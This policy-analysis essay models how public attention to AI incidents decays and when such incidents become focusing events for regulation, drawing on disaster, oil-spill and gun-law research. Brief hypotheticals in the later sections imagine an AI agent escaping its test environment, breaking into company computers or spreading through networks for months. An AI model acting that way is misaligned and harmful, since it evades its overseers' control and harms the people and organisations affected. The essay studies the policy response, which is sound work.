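A power law has no fixed half-life. If α is 1, attention halves between week 1 and week 2, again by week 4, and again by week 8. With a smaller α, each halving takes much longer. The formula gives infinite attention at the peak, so it can describe only what happens afterwards. Attention may decay like this when people keep prompting one another to respond. *Unraveling the Origin of Social Bursts in Collective Attention* describes earlier models of social media that use Hawkes processes, in which each event makes further events more likely. For example, one person's post might prompt two replies, one of which prompts an article, so that people are still discussing the subject long after the original news.

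Two-phase models add a slow loss to a fast one. The best-known version uses two exponentials:

A(t) = C₁ × e^(−at) + C₂ × e^(−bt)

In this model, people talk about something a great deal for a short time, and some of this talk passes into written records, which hold a little attention for much longer. The model fits yearly data on citations of papers and patents, and on online attention to songs, films and biographies. After an AI incident, the fast part would be news and conversation, and the slow part would be things like the official report and the court case. The slow part also fades, with its own half-life, although for a song or a biography that can take decades.

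Igarashi and colleagues wanted a model for days rather than years. They kept the fast exponential and replaced the slow one with a power law:

A(t) = C₁ × e^(−βt) + C₂ × t^(−α)

They interpret the two parts as two kinds of reader, those whose interest is temporary and those who stay interested and influence each other. Daily page counts can't confirm this, because they don't identify the readers. Under this model, early data is of limited use to forecasters, because the first weeks mostly reflect the temporary readers, while a restriction that has to last for years depends on the readers who stay interested.

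### How quickly attention to disasters fades

To fit their model, Igarashi and colleagues used daily views of English Wikipedia articles for 300 days after events between July 2015 and June 2020. The events were 34 earthquakes, 43 aviation accidents, 37 mass murders, 123 terrorist attacks and 8,684 deaths of notable people. The median rate of fast loss was similar in every category, between 0.39 and 0.45 a day, which is a half-life of between one and a half and two days. The slow part overtook the fast part after a median of 10 or 11 days.

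In the slow part, with α at 0.3, a typical value in their results, attention halves each time the elapsed time increases tenfold, so whatever remains on day 20 does not fall by half until about day 200. But if the fast part starts near the full height of the peak, the median figures imply that only about 3% of peak attention is left on day 10 or 11, and a little over 1% on day 20. Someone hoping that an incident will keep people engaged for months therefore has more reason to worry about how little attention is left when the slow part begins than about how quickly the remainder fades.

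Part of that long tail may also be an artefact. Igarashi and colleagues did not subtract a normal level, so steady readership unrelated to the event makes the decay look slower. They noticed this for notable people, whose pages often existed before they died and for whom α was only 0.22. An earlier analysis of celebrity deaths, which they cite, allowed for a constant background and found exponents of 1.34 in the news and 1.54 on Twitter. Some of that difference must come from the medium, but much of it probably comes from how the studies treated the normal level.

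The fit also doesn't settle which model is right. For aviation accidents, the exponential-plus-power-law model explained a median of 84.6% of the variation, against 82.2% for the two-exponential model. For mass murders, the two-exponential model fit very slightly better. Such small differences over 300 days are weak evidence about the third year, when the two curves would be far apart.

García-Gavilanes and colleagues had earlier studied aircraft crashes, using views of 206 articles in English and 80 in Spanish over the 50 days after the peak. They fitted three straight segments to the logarithm of the views, and the first break usually came after 3 to 10 days. The death toll did not affect how fast views declined, but it did affect the height of the peak. In English, this effect appeared only above about 40 deaths, where the peak rose steeply with the toll. After adjusting for the death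 toll, a crash involving a North American airline drew nearly 50 times as many English readers as one involving an African airline.

If the same holds for AI, a worse incident will get more attention but won't lose it any more slowly. Under exponential decay, doubling the peak adds exactly one half-life to the time attention takes to fall to a given level. Downs gives different reasons why people turn away, including boredom and realizing how much a solution would cost. If cost were the reason, it would be odd for attention to fade at the same speed after crashes with 5 deaths and crashes with 200. Boredom explains that better, at least among people reading about crashes.

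The crash study's half-lives in English range from 0.3 to 24 days, but they may be too high. García-Gavilanes and colleagues calculated them as one divided by the slope of the first segment. If they used natural logarithms, this gives the time for views to fall to 37% of their starting value, and the time to fall by half is about 30% shorter. Their model also fitted badly when something new happened soon after the crash, such as searchers finding the flight recorder. News of an AI incident may well come out in stages, as a company, its customers and outside investigators each publish what they know. Igarashi and colleagues left out any event whose views peaked five or more days after it happened, which would exclude many such incidents.

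Attention may also be getting shorter. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) analysed about 43 billion tweets and recorded the 50 most used hashtags in every hour. The average time a hashtag spent in the top 50 fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtags rose to their peaks and fell from them faster, but the peaks stayed the same height. The researchers found the same tendency in a century of books, four decades of cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments.

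The proposed explanation is that topics compete for a fixed amount of attention. In the model, a topic grows because people imitate one another, stalls because they get bored with it, and then loses out to newer topics. Raising only the rate at which people produce and consume content reproduced the steeper curves. The model doesn't include how serious a topic is or what it would take to deal with it, so it can't help explain why some topics return.

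This finding doesn't justify shortening every forecast by a third. Time in the top 50 measures turnover among the most popular hashtags, and a subject can drop off the list while millions of people are still discussing it. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also found almost no acceleration in Wikipedia traffic or scientific citations, which they thought might depend less on popularity. The Twitter data end in 2016, and the way people get their news has changed a great deal since.

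The medium makes an even larger difference than the decade. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, followed a million users of a news-sharing website and measured time in minutes. Interest in new stories faded more slowly than exponential decay would predict, at a rate that depended on the medium. Mentions of war in the Middle East in answers to the Gallup question faded far more slowly, with a half-life of roughly two months between April and July 2026, or anywhere from seven to nearly twelve weeks allowing for rounding. This estimate comes from two readings of a conflict that kept producing news, so attention to a single incident would probably fade faster. Still, half-lives range so widely, from two days on Wikipedia to two months in a poll, that they can't be interpreted without knowing what was counted.

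None of these studies measured attention to an AI incident. The tweets that Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected come closest, but they followed a product launch. Aircraft crashes are probably the best available comparison because they are sudden, technical and followed by an investigation, although people die in them. A forecaster has to build the attention series for the 2026 incidents from raw counts.

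### When other news gets in the way

A decay curve shows the average, and an incident can get much less attention than that if it happens in a week with a lot of other news. Eisensee and Strömberg measured how much less, and whether the difference affected what the government did. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and its victims got no American relief. A storm of similar size had hit India about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

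Two storms are weak evidence, so Eisensee and Strömberg examined 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Severe disasters attract both more news coverage and more aid, so simply comparing disasters that got coverage with those that didn't would have been misleading. The researchers needed factors that changed how much coverage a disaster got but were unrelated to its severity. They used whether the disaster happened around the time of the Olympic Games, and how many minutes the evening news gave to its top three stories, which they called news pressure.

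When the three leading items took up 2.4 more minutes than usual, the chance that a disaster got coverage fell by about 4 percentage points and the chance that it got relief fell by about 3. These effects are large, given that television covered only about one disaster in ten and the government sent relief to one in five. During the Olympics, a disaster needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as at other times. On the busiest news days, it needed almost six times as many as on the quietest. The result held when the most political Olympics were excluded and when the busiest periods were, which suggests that distracted officials were not the whole explanation.

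The effect of news coverage on relief varied between disasters. Averaged over all of them, coverage raised the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points. For disasters that were covered only because little else was happening, it raised the chance by around 70 points, with a wide margin of error. The government would have helped after the largest disasters even without coverage, and many small ones would have received nothing even with it, so coverage made a difference when officials could have decided either way.

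However, news coverage probably moves officials more easily on disaster relief than it would on a limit to AI training. At the time, an ambassador could release $25,000 by declaring a disaster, and hardly anyone in Washington had a reason to object, whereas a limit on AI training would have rich and well-organised opponents. When the networks covered a disaster, they usually aired their first story within a few days. The chance of a first story then fell quickly until about day 20, and 85% of the disasters that made the news did so on only one day. If an AI incident coincides with an election or a war, supporters of a restriction may miss most of the attention it would otherwise have drawn, and they won't necessarily get it when the other story ends.

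### A worked example

In this invented example, 3% of Americans normally name AI as the country's most important problem, and a serious incident raises the figure to 20%, or 17 points above normal. That would be unusually high, enough to have ranked AI second only to the government in Gallup's table for July 2026. The excess halves to 8.5 points after six weeks and to 4.25 after twelve. The forecaster wants to know when it will fall to 2 points, a level most politicians could safely ignore.

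If the decay is exponential with a half-life of six weeks, the excess falls from 17 points to 2 after 6 × log₂(17 ÷ 2), or about 18.5 weeks. After a year it is about 0.04 points, which is negligible.

Now suppose that the decline follows the same path for twelve weeks and then turns into a power law, so that the excess is 4.25 × (12 ÷ t)^α after t weeks. Every forecaster has the same data up to week 12, and the answers are very different:

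| Decay after week 12 | Excess reaches 2 points | Excess after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, half-life six weeks | 18.5 weeks | 0.04 points |
| Power law, α = 1 | 25.5 weeks | 1.0 points |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 54 weeks | 2.0 points |
| Power law, α = 0.3 | 148 weeks | 2.7 points |

Under the slowest power law, the pressure lasts nearly three years, eight times as long as under the exponential. At week 18, the exponential gives an excess of 2.1 points and the slowest power law gives 3.8. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.5 points for a figure of this size, so one poll would hardly be enough to tell them apart. By week 24 the gap is about 2.4 points, and a few polls in a row should show which is right, but any forecast made before then has to give a range.

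Some of the other assumptions matter less than the choice between an exponential and a slow power law, which concerns a part of the curve that nobody has observed yet. A half-life of four weeks lowers the exponential estimate to about 12 weeks, and a half-life of eight weeks raises it to about 25. Doubling the peak to 34 points adds six weeks.

The choice of threshold also matters, especially when the tail is slow. Lowering the threshold from 2 points to 1 adds six weeks to the exponential forecast, but with α at 0.5 it lengthens the forecast from about one year to about four. A forecaster who uses a slow tail therefore has to say how much attention is enough, and why, before giving a date.

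### Ways to get the estimate wrong

A forecaster who chooses the window after seeing the data can get almost any half-life. The median curve that Igarashi and colleagues fitted has a half-life of about two days when measured over its first ten days, but about six months when measured over days 20 to 200. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so an advocate or an opponent could pick whichever suited them. The forecaster should therefore write down the start date, the length of the window and the months that define the normal level before looking at the series. The forecaster should also decide beforehand how to treat a second burst of attention, whether it comes from new facts about the same incident or from another incident.

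The choice of incidents can bias the result in the same way. People remember the incidents that stayed in the news, so a forecaster who averages the half-lives of famous cases will overestimate how long attention to the next one will last. A safer list would include every incident that met some test on the day it became public, such as a report in two national newspapers, even if it was soon forgotten.

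Search and Wikipedia traffic is good evidence that people have heard about an incident, but it doesn't measure political pressure, even when the figures are accurate. After an AI system breaks into a company's computers, some people search because they are frightened, others because they want to know whether their password is safe, and others because they want to try the system. English Wikipedia also has readers all over the world, most of whom can't vote in an American election. Finding out whether people would hold a politician responsible for an incident requires polls about voting, or counts of actions that take some effort, such as writing to Congress.

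Forecasters also tend to treat the normal level of attention as fixed, even though AI keeps changing between incidents. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose by seven points in a year to 27%. This measures worry, not salience, but a rise of this size probably had some effect on how often people thought about AI. The small rise in Gallup's technology category in August 2026 came from a handful of people in a sample of about a thousand, too few to show whether the normal level has risen.

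In the invented example, suppose that the normal level rose from 3% to 5% during the four months after the incident because more people were losing work to AI. The excess due to the incident would still fall to 2 points in week 18.5, so its effect would be nearly gone, but the poll would show 7%. A forecaster who still subtracted the old 3% would get an excess of 4 points, slightly more than the slowest power law in the table predicts, and might wrongly conclude that the incident had a lasting effect. The rise in the normal level might help supporters of regulation more than a slow fade in attention to the incident would, since it would not shrink as the incident receded. But it would come from people worried about their jobs, who may want retraining or a tax on automation more than a halt to AI training.

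## Deciding whether an incident is a focusing event

Congress may pass a law after one incident and ignore another that drew the same number of searches and news stories. A decay curve can't be used to predict which incident will lead to a law. Birkland's work on focusing events is the main attempt to make that prediction, and it began with a stricter definition of "focusing event".

### What counts as a focusing event

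The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 and used it for three things: a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which people came to see as a sign of the rising cost of American medicine. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, proposed keeping only the crisis or disaster. Symbols and personal experiences don't happen at one definite time and place, and advocates are always trying to create symbols. A symbol also tends to reinforce something people already vaguely sense, while a disaster can force an issue on officials who would rather avoid it.

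Birkland's own definition dates from 1997. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper that Birkland co-wrote, quote it in full. It has five parts:

- The event is sudden. Specialists may have warned of it for years, but most politicians, reporters and voters don't expect it when and where it happens.
- It is relatively rare.
- It causes harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible.
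- The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on one place or one "community of interest", such as the customers of a single company.
- The public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time.

Concentration matters because it makes harm dramatic. Kingdon pointed out that a plane crash kills many people at once while road accidents kill them a few at a time, so aviation has focusing events more often than driving, although flying is safer. Timing probably matters because officials who hear of a problem early can decide how to describe it before others ask about it.

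Birkland calls an event that fits the definition a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can know how much attention it will focus until its effects appear. In his research, he looked for those effects over the two years after the event. A forecaster who has to judge an incident on the day the news breaks can only say whether it is a potential focusing event. It would be circular to count only the incidents that led to hearings and then conclude that focusing events lead to hearings.

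The launch of ChatGPT would not qualify even as a candidate, and was closer to Kingdon's idea of a symbol.

### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents

In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared four kinds of event in the United States. For each event, he recorded the number of deaths, the property damage and the number of people it might reasonably affect, then measured how much the agenda grew around it. He also studied who testified to congressional committees before and after the events.

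Earthquakes and hurricanes both cause visible deaths and damage, but only earthquakes had a strong group of advocates. In the 1970s, seismologists and engineers kept earthquakes in front of Congress and could use each new one to argue for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and the talk after them was mostly about relief. Congress created its earthquake programme in 1977, citing earthquakes in Alaska and California. It created a similar programme for windstorms only in 2004, modelling it on the earthquake programme and passing it as part of that programme's renewal. American hurricanes were no less destructive than earthquakes in those 27 years, but they lacked advocates who would use each one to argue for the same policy.

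Oil spill policy had organised groups on both sides. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and the public anger that followed ended a 14-year deadlock over federal spill legislation. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. After the spill, environmental groups testified to Congress much more often and were more likely to mention particular spills by name. Oil companies' representatives testified less often, and when they did, they discussed spills as a general problem and avoided linking it to the *Exxon Valdez*.

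After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, nuclear companies were much readier to testify than oil companies later were about the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Part of the reactor's fuel had melted, but the accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. The companies argued that the plant's layers of backup systems had prevented a disaster, so the accident showed that the safety system worked. The argument over nuclear power was already polarised, and Birkland concluded that the accident had less concrete results than the oil spill. Many people still blame it for the collapse of American reactor building, but Baumgartner and Jones found that civilian nuclear power was dead for practical purposes by 1974, five years before the accident. A forecaster who credits an event with a change should check whether the change had already begun.

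The comparison suggests that organised advocates matter at least as much as the amount of damage. It can't show how much more, because the oil spill and the nuclear accident differed in several ways, including how visible the harm was. Birkland has also acknowledged that his models measured how much people discussed an event and not what they said about it, and that researchers like him tend to choose disaster-prone subjects, which could make disasters look more influential than they are.

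AI resembles nuclear power more than hurricanes in that organised groups exist on both sides and many incidents leave no damage that a camera could record. A company whose monitoring system catches an AI agent misbehaving can say, as the nuclear industry did, that its safeguards worked. Companies' willingness to talk about an incident is therefore an early sign of how it will develop. Those that volunteer to testify probably think they can present the incident as a success, while those that stay away or speak only about "AI risks" in general probably think the details will hurt them.

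### How groups widen an issue or contain it

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people join it, so the losing side tries to draw more people in while the winning side tries to keep them out. A disaster helps the losing side. The *Exxon Valdez* spill gave environmental groups pictures of oil-covered animals in a place that Americans thought of as pristine wilderness. Birkland thinks the same spill in an industrial port would have looked like one more case of environmental damage.

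Defenders of existing policy have an easier task, because they mostly need to wait. After school shootings, the National Rifle Association and its allies say that it is wrong to exploit a tragedy for political gain and unwise to act in haste. Both arguments delay a decision until fewer people are paying attention. Defenders may also claim that nobody could have foreseen the event, which shifts blame from the people in charge to chance. AI companies would have trouble making this claim, because researchers, including some of their own staff, have published warnings for years. Those warnings also create a problem for the companies' critics, because people may not be shocked by an incident they expected.

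An event can also bring attention to so many problems at once that advocates lose control of the debate. After the shooting at Columbine High School in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, music, lax parents and a lack of school funding. Congress could not easily regulate entertainment, does not run schools, and would not pass strong gun control. It settled for harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security and violence prevention. Birkland expects the range of proposals to widen quickly after any focusing event and then narrow to what is politically feasible.

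After a serious AI incident, people might blame poor computer security, careless testing, freely downloadable models or competition with China. Congress could fund computer security without offending anyone powerful, but a limit on training would meet immediate opposition. Supporters of a limit would have to persuade people that training was the cause before the range of proposals narrowed.

### Changing the agenda and learning from an event

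An event can change the agenda without policymakers learning from it. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland uses "learning" only for cases in which policymakers design a better policy by deliberately using information that a disaster revealed. By that standard, a new law is little evidence of learning. DeLeo and colleagues point out that legislators often respond to an event by giving existing programmes more money without examining whether those programmes work.

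The American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows the difference. Within seven weeks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's powers to investigate terrorism and included many provisions the political right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks did not exist until more than a year later, and it reported in 2004, after the Department of Homeland Security had started work. Aviation specialists had long known that hijackers might rush a cockpit, and the attacks gave them a chance to propose nearly every security measure they already had in mind, from cockpit doors to bomb detectors.

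Policy on natural disasters has often gone against what experts had learned. They broadly agree that the best time to reduce damage is before a disaster, and a 2005 study estimated that each dollar spent on this work brought four dollars in benefits. Yet under the main federal disaster law of 1988, states could get money for it only after a disaster struck. By mid-1996 the programme that provided this money had spent less than 2% as much as general disaster relief. In 2000 Congress created a fund for work done in advance, but Birkland considered the sums too small to make much difference. He argued that voters reward politicians for fast relief and that people lose interest in the next disaster once they start rebuilding.

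A costly disaster may even hinder prevention. *Defocusing Disasters* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a climate disaster makes people take the risk more seriously but also destroys output and uses up public money on reconstruction. As a result, greater attention may not lead to more policy against climate change. A limit on AI training would cost the government little directly, so the model applies only loosely. But an AI incident that damaged the economy could make legislators more reluctant to give up the growth they expected from new AI models.

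What policymakers learn also matters. In instrumental learning, officials find out whether their rules and tools work. They may also reconsider what the problem is, or whether anyone should be doing the activity at all, which researchers variously call social or political learning. After an oil spill, for example, officials could ask for safer tankers or reconsider whether to drill in Alaska.

If an AI agent broke out of a test environment, the instrumental response would be stronger isolation and a duty to report escapes. Stopping the training of more capable agents would require people to question whether to train them at all. DeLeo and colleagues expect events that fade quickly to produce instrumental learning at most, so a dramatic but quickly forgotten incident could lead to better containment rules and do little for supporters of a halt.

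### Crises that go on for months

COVID-19 is a hard case for Birkland's definition. DeLeo, Birkland and two colleagues found that the pandemic was rare and plainly harmful, but not sudden for American policymakers. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, three weeks before the first confirmed American case. The harm was also global, and American health officials knew of the virus at least a week before the general public did. Most people probably paid little attention until the press began covering it heavily in February and March.

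The pandemic dominated the agenda anyway. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*, which publishes what members say in Congress, in each of 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. They estimated how the number of cases of COVID-19, SARS, Ebola and two kinds of influenza affected each count. For every 1.7 million additional COVID-19 cases (one standard deviation), they reported almost 70% more entries in the *Record* and over 300% more stories in the newspaper. SARS raised both counts by much less.

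They seem to have read the model's coefficients directly as percentages. Such a model normally uses a logarithmic scale, on which the same coefficients would mean about twice as many entries and about thirty times as many stories. Their conclusion that COVID-19 outweighed every earlier outbreak still holds after this correction, though their data covered only the pandemic's first months.

Congress passed 11 laws in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws paid for testing, treatment and economic support, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, but none was designed to prevent the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues thought Congress would probably reform public health once the crisis receded. In December 2022 it did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but it left out a proposed commission to investigate what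 had gone wrong. These preventive reforms were rather modest after nearly three years of extraordinary attention.

To make room for cases like this, DeLeo and colleagues sort events by how quickly signs of the problem accumulate and by how long its effects last:

| | Lasts weeks to a couple of months | Lasts several months to more than a year |
|---|---|---|
| Signs build up gradually | Small Ebola outbreaks, which American policymakers mostly ignored | Avian influenza, which gave officials time to prepare |
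| Signs build up rapidly | SARS and most natural disasters, with strong attention that soon fades | COVID-19, with several chances to pass laws, mostly for relief |

The boundaries between cells are loose, and an issue can move from one to another. People first saw COVID-19 as a series of case counts and later treated it as a single event. They noticed milestones such as 100,000 deaths more than daily totals. Job losses from AI could change in the same way, rising slowly for years while economists dispute the number, until a run of large layoffs makes people treat them as one crisis.

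An AI system that kept spreading through computer networks for months would be the nearest equivalent to a pandemic. It would give supporters of a restriction more than one chance to act, but officials would spend much of their time on the emergency itself. The pandemic also shows that a large enough event can dominate the agenda while failing most of Birkland's criteria. Forecasters can't count on that for warning shots, which by definition fall short of catastrophe.

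### What repetition does

The evidence is mixed on whether repeated incidents make people more or less alarmed. Kingdon thought that one accident might look like a fluke while two close together looked like a trend. In his interviews with transport specialists, every mention of air accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the next spring. The anthrax letters that Americans received within weeks of the September 2001 attacks had a similar effect, although nobody could show a connection between the letters and the attacks. DeLeo and colleagues cite research on floods suggesting that a single event seldom opens a policy window, which instead opens as experience of the problem accumulates.

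However, Birkland has suggested that events may stop working as focusing events once they become frequent. Frequent events are also less informative, because an event adds to a debate only if it reveals a new cause or a new way to prevent the harm. In fields where accidents are common, specialists usually know most of the causes and preventive measures already.

*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) reported evidence that disasters now draw less public attention than they used to. It compared a year of Google searches for each of 18 hurricanes, six from before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after it. Attention was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it. The article attributes the decline to a flood of information and misinformation, together with political polarisation, which it says weakened the power of events and of the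 stories people tell about them. It calls this weakening narrative numbing.

That explanation is plausible, but each group had only six hurricanes. Hurricanes vary greatly in strength and in how many people live in their path, so two or three unusually destructive ones in the first group could produce much of the difference. During the pandemic, hurricanes also competed with the largest news story in decades, as foreign disasters did with the Olympics in Eisensee and Strömberg's work. That competition can't easily explain the low figures afterwards, but a change in how people look for information might. The hurricane study also didn't isolate the effect of repetition, because hurricanes happened every year before the pandemic too, so it is better evidence that people have become harder to reach than that they have grown used to hurricanes.

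Police killings in the United States show that one case of a frequent kind of event can still draw exceptional attention. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm* explains that police kill many unarmed Black men every year, and almost none of the deaths has received anything like the coverage of George Floyd's in 2020. The political scientist Amber Boydstun, who studied why, noted that there was a shocking video but that the case was not otherwise unusual. Earlier deaths had apparently not left the public permanently indifferent. They may even have increased the attention to Floyd's, since many people already recognized the video as part of a pattern.

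It is probably safest to assume that two or three AI incidents within a few months will reinforce one another, and that later ones of the same kind will draw less and less attention unless something about them is new. A second case of an AI agent breaking into a company might suggest a trend, while a tenth might be covered only in the technology pages unless it shut down a hospital. Forecasters who expect each incident to add as much pressure as the last would then be wrong about most of them, and would underestimate the rare one that broke the pattern.

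### A checklist for an AI incident

A forecaster can turn this research into questions to answer within days of an incident becoming public, before its effects can influence the answers:

1. Did politicians, general reporters and the public expect anything like it? Warnings from specialists don't make it less sudden.
2. How many similar incidents became public in the past two years, and what is new about this one?
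3. What harm can a non-specialist see, such as deaths, closed services or lost savings? If the harm is only potential, do independent experts agree that it could have been much worse?
4. Can reporters name a place or group that suffered?
5. When did the company find out, when did officials, and when did the public?
6. Which organised groups are ready to use the incident, and is the industry eager to discuss it or avoiding it?
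7. Do people describe it as a failure of safeguards or as proof that they worked, and do they blame the training of AI models or something else?
8. Is it over, or will new harm keep appearing?

Adding up the answers into a score would be a mistake, because the weights are unknown and COVID-19 would have scored badly. I would give the most weight to visible harm and organised advocates, because they best distinguish the *Exxon Valdez* from Three Mile Island and earthquakes from hurricanes. Three kinds of AI incident are hard to classify even with the list.

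Birkland's definition of a focusing event explicitly includes events that reveal the possibility of future harm, so an AI agent that escapes its test environment and does nothing further could qualify. If Three Mile Island is a guide, such an incident will get hearings, but each side will interpret it to suit its case. Specialists might take it very seriously while the public hardly reacts, in which case any effect would appear first on the governmental agenda. An independent investigation would matter more than usual because the public would have no damage to look at and would have to decide whom to believe.

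Some AI incidents might harm people in many places, for example by stealing data from people in fifty countries or defrauding thousands of strangers. Birkland requires the harm to be concentrated in a geographical area or a "community of interest". The second option covers some of these cases, because the customers of one bank are a recognisable group even if they never meet. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) argue in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* that the requirement should be dropped, because it excludes financial crises and corporate scandals, which can focus public attention just as well as a disaster in one town.

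To test whether a data scandal moves voters, researchers surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in 2023. They randomly assigned some to read about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained private data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and others to read a neutral article about a well-known retailer.

People who read about the scandal were more likely to support regulating technology companies in all four countries, and the effect was about the same on the political left and right. On a five-point scale, support rose by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. The issue's personal importance to readers, which is more relevant to forecasting, rose by 0.44 points on average. Readers also became much angrier, which the researchers thought explained nearly all of the other changes. Intentions to sign petitions, protest or contact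 a politician increased clearly only in Germany and the United States.

The experiment shows that harm without a location can raise salience, but it did not measure how long the rise lasts, because participants answered soon after reading. The researchers also gave them the article to read. After a real incident, many people would never see an article about it, and those who did would see other news the same day.

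Late disclosure can make an incident fail Birkland's test, which requires officials and the public to learn of an event at about the same time. If a company reveals in September that its system attacked someone in April, officials may have known for months. Culpepper and colleagues think this test is too strict as well. Goldman Sachs knew that the market was collapsing in 2008 well before the public did, and the crash still focused attention on financial regulation. Participants in Culpepper and colleagues' study read about Cambridge Analytica five years after the story became public, and it still made them angry.

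Delayed disclosure can help an incident focus attention if people conclude that the company hid it, because they then have someone to blame. But delay also gives companies and officials time to prepare an explanation and fix the fault, so they can announce the problem and its solution together. A forecaster should start the decay curve on the day of disclosure and expect a weaker response if the announcement includes a convincing fix.

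## Finding out who is ready to use the opening

A company that announces a fault together with its fix has a proposal ready on the day the public hears of the problem, while its critics may have only a demand. John Kingdon, who introduced the term "focusing event", built a theory around such differences. He argued that a solution usually has to exist before anyone is looking for it, because attention moves on too fast for officials to notice a problem, ask experts for solutions and then pick the best one.

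### Three streams and the people who join them

*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes three processes that Kingdon called streams because each runs largely on its own until something brings them together.

In the problem stream, people compete to persuade officials that some condition needs action. Events help them do this, and so do sudden changes in statistics. A jump in unemployment from 6% to 10% attracts far more attention than a rate that has been 10% for years. Kingdon thought that even a major event might not hold attention unless it confirmed a worry people already had. The AI incidents of 2026 probably confirmed one, since most Americans were already uneasy about the pace of AI.

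The policy stream consists of proposals that researchers, congressional staff and interest-group analysts write, criticise and revise, often for years, in a process Kingdon called "softening up". The proposals that last are usually workable and affordable, fit the values of specialists in the field, and look as if politicians might accept them. Kingdon also thought that officials may give a problem sustained attention only when they know that a solution exists. If so, a forecaster would be wrong to treat how fast attention fades and whether a bill is ready as separate questions, because a credible bill may slow the fading.

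The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from interest groups and the "national mood". Kingdon used "mood" to mean what politicians believe the public feels, which can differ from what polls find. Zahariadis has treated it as a collective emotion, chiefly fear, that usually blocks policies rather than helping to pass them. On that view, a frightening AI incident might more easily stop a bill loosening the rules for developers than help pass one halting training.

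A policy window opens when the three streams can be joined. Kingdon called the people who join them policy entrepreneurs. They may be legislators, officials or lobbyists, and they spend years promoting a favourite proposal while they wait for a problem to attach it to. They are more likely to succeed if they are persistent and have access to powerful people and, Zahariadis adds, if they ask for a large change in small steps. Some AI policies suit this approach well. For example, reporting rules for large training runs could come first and licences later. A halt is harder to introduce in steps, because a partial halt may only move the training to another company or country.

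Cairney and Zahariadis describe a policy entrepreneur in one Canadian municipality who used an emergency that threatened but never happened to keep emergency planning on the agenda. The policy changed, but the result was modest, about $100,000 of equipment. A near miss can evidently open a window, though this one was small and the local government had few people who might object.

### Why windows close

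Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, summarises Kingdon's reasons for windows closing:

- the problem seems to have been fixed;
- people conclude that nothing is going to happen;
- the crisis passes, or a key person leaves;
- no single proposal emerges.

Only the third reason depends much on how quickly the public loses interest. The others can close a window while people are still alarmed, so the half-life of attention is better treated as a rough upper limit on how long an incident's window stays open than as an estimate.

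Congress's response to the Deepwater Horizon disaster fits several of these reasons. The drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers, and its well leaked nearly 5 million barrels of oil before BP stopped the leak in mid-July. About two weeks later, the House passed a drilling safety bill by 209 votes to 193. The Senate never voted on it, and in November the Republicans won control of the House. The bill's supporters failed to use the opening even though they had a drafted proposal and the disaster was far larger than the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

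Kingdon, quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, says that those who miss an opening must wait for the next. The wait can be useful. Birkland found that Congress acted quickly on aviation security after September 2001 partly because officials had already debated many of the measures after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and the loss of TWA Flight 800 in 1996. Wiener's AI bill in California followed a similar course on a smaller scale, returning in a narrower form a year after it was vetoed. A failed proposal therefore raises the odds of a law after the next incident, provided someone keeps working on it.

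### What state legislatures did after mass shootings

Either side of a policy debate may use the opening that a disaster creates, and the best evidence on which side does comes from American gun laws. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) studied 169 mass shootings between 1989 and 2014 and every firearm bill they could find in the 50 state legislatures. They counted incidents in which someone shot dead at least four people, including at least three who were not the killer's relatives or partners, and left out gang killings and other crimes.

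Their method works because nobody can predict where the next mass shooting will be. They compared the change in a state's gun legislation after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period, allowing for each state's usual level of legislative activity and for national trends. Of the 32 economic, demographic and policy factors they tested, only unemployment was associated with a higher chance of a shooting, so the shootings probably caused the differences in legislation that followed.

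A mass shooting led to 15% more firearm bills in the state over the next year, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death increased the number of bills by about 2.3%. These shootings accounted for only 0.13% of gun deaths. By the study's very rough estimate, 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides would prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. More television coverage was also associated with more bills, but deadlier shootings got more coverage, so the two effects are hard to separate.

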